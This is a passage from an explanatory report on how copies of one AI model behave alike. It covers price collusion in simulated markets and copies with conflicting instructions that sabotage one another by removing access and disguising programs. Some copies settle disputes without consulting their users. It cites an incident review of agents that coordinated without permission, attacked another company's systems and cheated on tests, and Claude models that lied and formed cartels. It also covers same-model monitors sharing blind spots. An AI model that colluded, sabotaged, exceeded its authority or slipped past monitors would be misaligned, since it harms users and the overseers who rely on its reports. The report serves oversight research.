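Using different models didn't reliably prevent high prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, while those that included Claude were less so. Only a market with four different models was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly found that a large and a small model can collude, with the large one setting a high price and the small one following. It also found that prices were sensitive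 to a plain instruction not to collude.

Some evidence also comes from real markets, though it involves older pricing software, not language models. According to Lee, profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### Copies with conflicting instructions

Having the same weights doesn't make copies cooperate if their instructions conflict. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of one model shared a server. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

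The copies quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They removed one another's access, shut down competing programs and disguised their own. Their similarity probably made the conflict worse, because each copy interpreted the others' work as hostile and responded in much the same way.

The outcome depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the copies explained their instructions and undid the damage. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy locking out the others or never settled. Greater ability alone didn't prevent conflict, since some copies of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 won by force before agreeing to a truce.

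When copies settle a conflict among themselves, the result isn't always what their users want. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments. That ended the conflict, but the decision belonged to the people who gave the instructions, and it would often be better for copies to stop and ask them. Anthropic designed the test after noticing similar behaviour in real use, but the test's instructions couldn't all be satisfied, which makes conflict much more likely than in ordinary work.

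### How much copies will differ in practice

Apart from the petrol prices, the findings in this section come from games, simulations and deliberately simple tests. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different histories and many will use other companies' models. Different contexts can help, as the mixed messages about traffic did. Using different models may help less than hoped, because different models' errors also overlap and some models collude with each other. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

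Similarity is also useful when copies need to agree. They can adopt the same file format or term without a long negotiation, and a good rule for dividing work will make sense to all of them. When they need to act differently, a coordinator can help by, for example, numbering the copies or making each one wait a random time before it asks for a slot in a queue.

These measures are easiest to apply when one operator runs all the copies. If thousands of customers use the same model independently, nobody has a list of the copies or the authority to number them. Their agents may still send requests at the same moment, even if they never communicate with each other.

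## Copies that check and oversee other copies

Operators also use copies to catch each other's mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes starts other instances to review its own code, and many companies have models grade answers, approve proposals or monitor other agents. A review is useful only if the reviewer notices what the author missed, and a reviewer with the same weights often misses the same things.

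### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose that each reviewer of a program misses 10% of its faults. If the misses are independent, three reviewers all miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But an average of 10% can also come from two different kinds of fault. One fault in ten might be of a kind that each reviewer misses 90% of the time, while each misses only about 1.1% of the rest. The chance that all three miss a fault is then

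0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.011³ = 7.3%.

That is 73 times the figure for independent reviewers, and practically all of it comes from the difficult kind of fault.

Most of the benefit here comes from the first reviewer, which catches nearly all the ordinary faults. Nine in ten of the faults it misses are therefore difficult ones, and a second copy misses 81% of what the first one missed. It would take 44 copies to bring the share of faults that every copy misses down to 0.1%. If copies always missed the difficult faults, no number of copies would reach that level.

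These assumptions aren't extreme. The reviewers' misses have a correlation r of 0.79, close to the average of 0.78 among copies of the 13 small models described earlier. But the 0.78 comes from exam questions, and copies' misses might overlap more or less when they look for faults.

### Lessons from redundant software

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Chen and Avizienis proposed it by analogy with redundant hardware. Some systems treated disagreement as an alarm instead of voting. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, for example, signals turned red if two programs gave different results. Both methods fail if the programs make the same mistake at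 the same time.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if they failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed.

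About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when a computer rounds its results. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults turned up at both of the universities the programmers attended. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch the mistakes that only one programmer makes and miss the common ones. The first reviewer in the example above has the same effect.

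The programs were short and most of the programmers had little work experience, so the numbers may not apply to large projects. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* replied that they had misdescribed it. The study had concluded that redundancy may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that redundancy is useless. Later work by Hatton also did not find that versions failed independently, but concluded that several versions can still be worth having.

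Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already traced such joint failures to differences in difficulty between inputs. Their formula is the one that gave the correlation between copies, applied to failures. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input, and p its average over all inputs, then

chance that two versions both fail = p² + Var(θ).

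Eckhardt and Lee call θ the "intensity of coincident errors".

Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when versions use deliberately different methods. If methods A and B have separate failure chances for each input, then

chance that both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, so two different versions can do better than two independent ones. In the reviewing example, suppose a second reviewer also misses 10% of faults but struggles with a different tenth of them. Together, the two reviewers miss 0.21% of faults, compared with 8.1% for two copies of one reviewer and 1% for two independent reviewers. It would take 37 copies of either reviewer to match this pair.

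It is less clear how well this works for AI-written programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured whether these programs were correct, varied and well written, but not whether separately generated programs fail independently.

### Judges that favour similar models

A model that judges an answer without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it is likely to miss mistakes it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this leads judges to favour models similar to themselves.

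Their measure of similarity compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions would agree about 41% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 65% of the time, their similarity is about 0.4. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

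Nine AI models judged written answers from 39 models to difficult questions on many subjects, and they gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Some of this was justified, since the better models were also more like the judges, but similarity and score were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65, after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

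So excluding a model from judging its own work isn't enough to make the judging fair. A copy is the extreme case, because it is identical to the model it judges. The study can't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge while keeping it equally capable.

Similarity also matters when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger models improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. A model has less to learn in this way from its own copy, which tends to make the same mistakes.

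The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same in a comparison of over 350 models. If this trend continues, suitable second reviewers will become harder to find as models improve and people rely more on AI oversight.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a fifth of all programs contain a serious fault, and each reviewer approves every sound program and misses 10% of faulty ones. After one approval, the chance that a program is faulty falls from 20% to 2.4%. Three independent approvals would lower it to 0.025%. Three approvals from copies that have the blind spot described above lower it only to 1.8%, so the second and third approvals add very little.

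The same problem appears in panels of different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives the panel an effective size of 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

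When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of that quality would be unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Agreement was still informative, because when the panel split, the majority was wrong 37% of the time. A user could reasonably trust a unanimous verdict more than a split one, but much less than a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges.

The study also estimates that panels of people had an effective size of 4.0 to 5.8, but this comparison favours people. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so the human majority was right by definition, even when every model disagreed with it.

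*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on diagnosing where school pupils had gone wrong in mathematics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the human reference at only 0.52 to 0.60. Someone who checked only whether the models agreed would have overrated them. But the two human raters also agreed with each other at only about 0.6 before they discussed their differences, so some of the gap may come from cases that are hard to judge.

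Unanimity can be much less reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight of a model's candidate answers agreed. On three standard tests, 13 to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a test for specialists, all eight answers agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, looked for a way to find the correct answer by voting, without an outside check. They collected 25 answers per question from each of five open models and tried five ways of combining them, such as giving confident answers more weight. None was consistently better than a single answer. One method picks the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted. It works when a well-informed minority knows both the correct answer and the mistake everyone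 else will make, but the models were better at predicting each other's answers than at identifying the correct one. The tests used only 335 questions, all with two possible answers, so they could have missed a gain of a few points.

The same researchers also gave models random strings of characters and told them to pick A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a score of up to 0.35, even though no knowledge could help them choose. Shared knowledge therefore can't explain all the similarity between models.

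Other attempts to improve voting also had little success. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 pieces of code and predict one another's verdicts. Every method that used these predictions was about a point less accurate than a plain majority vote. When Laddha and colleagues formed panels of three from their best small judges, voting added only 0.06 points.

Disagreement among advisers can help a user judge how independent they are. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that independent advisers should split often, where a split means at least two votes on each side. As the group grows, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, but never does if each is right more than 80% of the time. The group size at which a split becomes more likely is 14 if each adviser is right 70% of the time, and six if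 each is right 60% of the time.

Users should be suspicious of a group of copies that almost always agrees. Five independent advisers who are each right 80% of the time would be unanimous on only about a third of questions. If five copies with that accuracy are almost always unanimous, asking all five is barely better than asking one. Unusually high agreement can also come from a mix of easy and hard questions, so Sasahara and colleagues treat it as evidence of shared errors only after accounting for how hard the questions are.

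### How many approvals to require

Requiring every reviewer to approve can reduce the chance of accepting a dangerous mistake, but it also rejects more good work. Most of the benefit can disappear when reviewers make the same errors.

The table describes three hypothetical reviewers. Each wrongly rejects 10% of sound programs, independently of the others, and wrongly approves 10% of faulty ones. In the last column, almost all of their wrong approvals involve one kind of fault, which each reviewer misses 99% of the time.

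| Rule | Sound programs rejected | Faulty programs approved, independent misses | Faulty programs approved, shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must approve | 27.1% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10.0% |

Suppose reviewers check 100 sound and 100 faulty programs, and each wrong rejection counts as 1 penalty point and each wrong approval as 20. If misses are independent, the strict rule totals 29 points and the majority rule 59. With the blind spot, the majority rule does better, with 203 points to the strict rule's 221, but neither rule does much about the faults that matter most.

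In the second case, approval by two of the three reviewers is stronger evidence that a program is sound than approval by all three. About 12% of the programs that all three approve are faulty, compared with 1.2% of those that only two approve. Faulty programs in the reviewers' shared blind spot nearly always get three approvals, while sound programs often get a mistaken objection from one reviewer. This reversal depends on reviewers making independent mistakes about sound programs and shared mistakes about faulty ones.

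Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured these two kinds of correlation separately. They had 28 models approve or reject items in four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. The models cast 174,384 votes in total. Repeated votes by one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. (These are correlations between hidden scores, as in the earlier model of mixed teams, so they aren't the same as r.)

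Li and Hai then used half of the items to choose how many approvals to require and the other half to test the choice. A simple majority had an expected cost of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold based on the costs of the two mistakes while assuming independence reduced this to 52.5. Including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.8 and changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

Most of the benefit therefore came from considering which mistake is worse, which requires knowing the reviewers' individual error rates but not how their errors correlate. The study only covered cases where a wrong approval counts between a quarter and four times as much as a wrong rejection, and in safety work the ratio may be far higher. The test items also came from the same four tasks as the items used to choose the thresholds, so the thresholds might not suit other kinds of work.

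### What sameness means for alignment

If a model has an alignment flaw, meaning a tendency to act in ways its developers and users don't intend, every copy has it, though it may appear only in certain contexts. A copy reviewing another copy's actions may show the same flaw, or may find a bad action acceptable for the same reasons.

Using identical copies also changes how failures are spread over time. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If their failures are independent, about 100 misbehave every day, and people can plan for that. If the failures all depend on one trigger, such as a document that every copy reads, then on average no copies misbehave on 99 days out of 100, and all 10,000 misbehave on the remaining day. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the second could overwhelm any team that has to respond.

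Sameness also makes copies easier to test and fix. A test of one copy applies to every other copy that receives similar inputs, whereas an employer can't learn about 10,000 employees by interviewing one. If developers find a flaw and correct it in the weights, they can replace every copy with the improved version, but any side effect they miss will spread just as widely.

Tests also have to be large enough and include the right situations. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 tasks, but would occur about 100 times in a million.

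*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three incidents that make these concerns less theoretical. In one, OpenAI agents under test coordinated without permission and attacked another company's systems. In another, Anthropic agents coordinated across test runs that should have been separate. In the third, a human hacking group used many Claude agents for espionage, which is evidence about misuse rather than about what agents do unprompted.

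Anderson concludes that a group of agents isn't necessarily safe just because each agent is safe individually. Some of the OpenAI agents said they continued partly because their peers were doing the same, and Anderson thinks that when one copy starts to misbehave in a certain situation, others are likely to follow. The evidence is limited. The agents that joined in were probably already trying to cheat on their task, so the group may have encouraged them without being the original cause. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests, and investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote.

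Anderson also predicts that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because ambitious goals require more help. That is plausible, but the OpenAI group stuck to the modest goal of getting the answers to its tests.

### Why a test of one copy can miss what a group does

Testing a copy alone can't show how it would respond to messages from other copies. In one case from the naming game, a preference appeared only in groups of six or more.

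Tests of one or a few copies can also miss rare behaviour that spreads. If each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of starting some unwanted behaviour, a test of one copy will almost certainly miss it, and a test of ten has only a 1% chance of finding it. In a group of 1,000, the chance that at least one copy starts is 63%. If the others imitate what they see, the whole group may behave in a way that none of the tests revealed.

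Developers rarely test models in groups before releasing them. Anderson found only two examples in the published safety reports: some basic tests of group ability for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated market in which agents run competing businesses. A better test would use several group sizes, include some copies that misbehave on purpose, and measure how many others follow. It would be expensive and still couldn't cover every group that might form after release.

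Training copies to resist bad influence also has risks. Anderson reports that Claude models lied and formed cartels in the simulated market after Anthropic trained them to withstand hostile agents, and that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training and some business training. Resistance to other agents' influence may also make an agent harder for people to correct.

### Remedies and what they cost

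The most obvious remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. Li and Hai's measurements support this, since errors overlapped less between different models than between repeated votes by one model.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared having a model judge its own candidate answers with having a panel of other models choose among them by agreement. The panel chose better on all seven benchmarks, and the result held when a different model produced the answers. On the harder benchmarks, the panel also beat a vote among the model's own answers.

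These results don't contradict *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, because a panel of other models can be better than a model judging itself and still be no better than the best available judge. Models from different companies can also make similar errors. In the nine-judge study, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of judges from different companies, and a panel with one judge per family had an effective size of just 1.9.

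An operator may have to accept a weaker model to get a different one, but that can be worthwhile. In the first example of this section, a second copy reduces the share of missed faults only from 10% to 8.1%. A different, weaker model that misses 30% of every kind of fault would reduce it to 3%, though it might also object to sound work more often.

Giving the reviewer new information is another option. In the medical study, the researchers found documents with arguments against a unanimous answer and asked the model again. This changed 14 to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3 to 6% of the right ones. Simply telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers tested, which fits the earlier finding that personas add no knowledge.

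Even so, the documents left many wrong answers unchanged and changed some right ones. If 20% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and the documents change 20% of those and 4.5% of the right ones, then about half of the changed answers were originally wrong. Sending all the changed answers to a doctor would reduce the error rate among the rest only from 20% to about 17%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the documents changed 54% of the wrong answers but also up to 28% of the right ones, so a doctor would have many more cases to review.

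Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment can avoid the shared blind spot altogether. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review and fixed rules alongside judges with different training. It warns that a shared failure looks exactly like successful confirmation, because every agent reports no problems. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but they don't need to check every program. If 1.8% of approved programs are faulty, as in the earlier example, a careful review of 200 chosen at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one faulty program.

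A formal check can also be less independent than it looks. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn clinical trial documents into precise conditions and another write code from the same documents. A proof tool then checked whether the code met the conditions. In some cases the second model had reused the first model's definition, so the code passed without any independent reading of the document. Two separate readings by the same model agreed only 59% of the time, which suggests that disagreements between copies can at least reveal unclear passages.

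*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that control becomes harder once agents from different organisations interact. A company can choose a different model to review its own agents, but it can't stop its suppliers and customers from using the same one.

### Measuring shared errors first

Before relying on a panel, an operator can test it on work with known faults and count how often all the reviewers miss the same one. In the nine-judge study, the estimate of effective size stabilized after about 200 items. The study recommends caution if the effective size is less than half the number of judges, but this threshold is rather arbitrary because it gets stricter as the panel grows. A panel of three meets it with a correlation of up to 0.5, but a panel of nine fails it with any correlation above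 0.125, even though the six extra judges may have done no harm. The share of serious faults that every reviewer misses is a more useful measure for safety.

If the same model invents the test faults, it may include only those it knows how to recognise. Faults that earlier reviews and tests missed are a better guide, because the easy ones are already gone.

Such tests are impractical for very rare failures. If two reviewers each miss one dangerous fault in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Confirming that would take about three million test faults without a single joint miss. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that experiments can't establish that redundant programs fail independently at the failure rates life-critical systems require, and that the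 other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A panel of AI reviewers has the same problem, so its approval alone does not justify letting an agent take an action that could be catastrophic.
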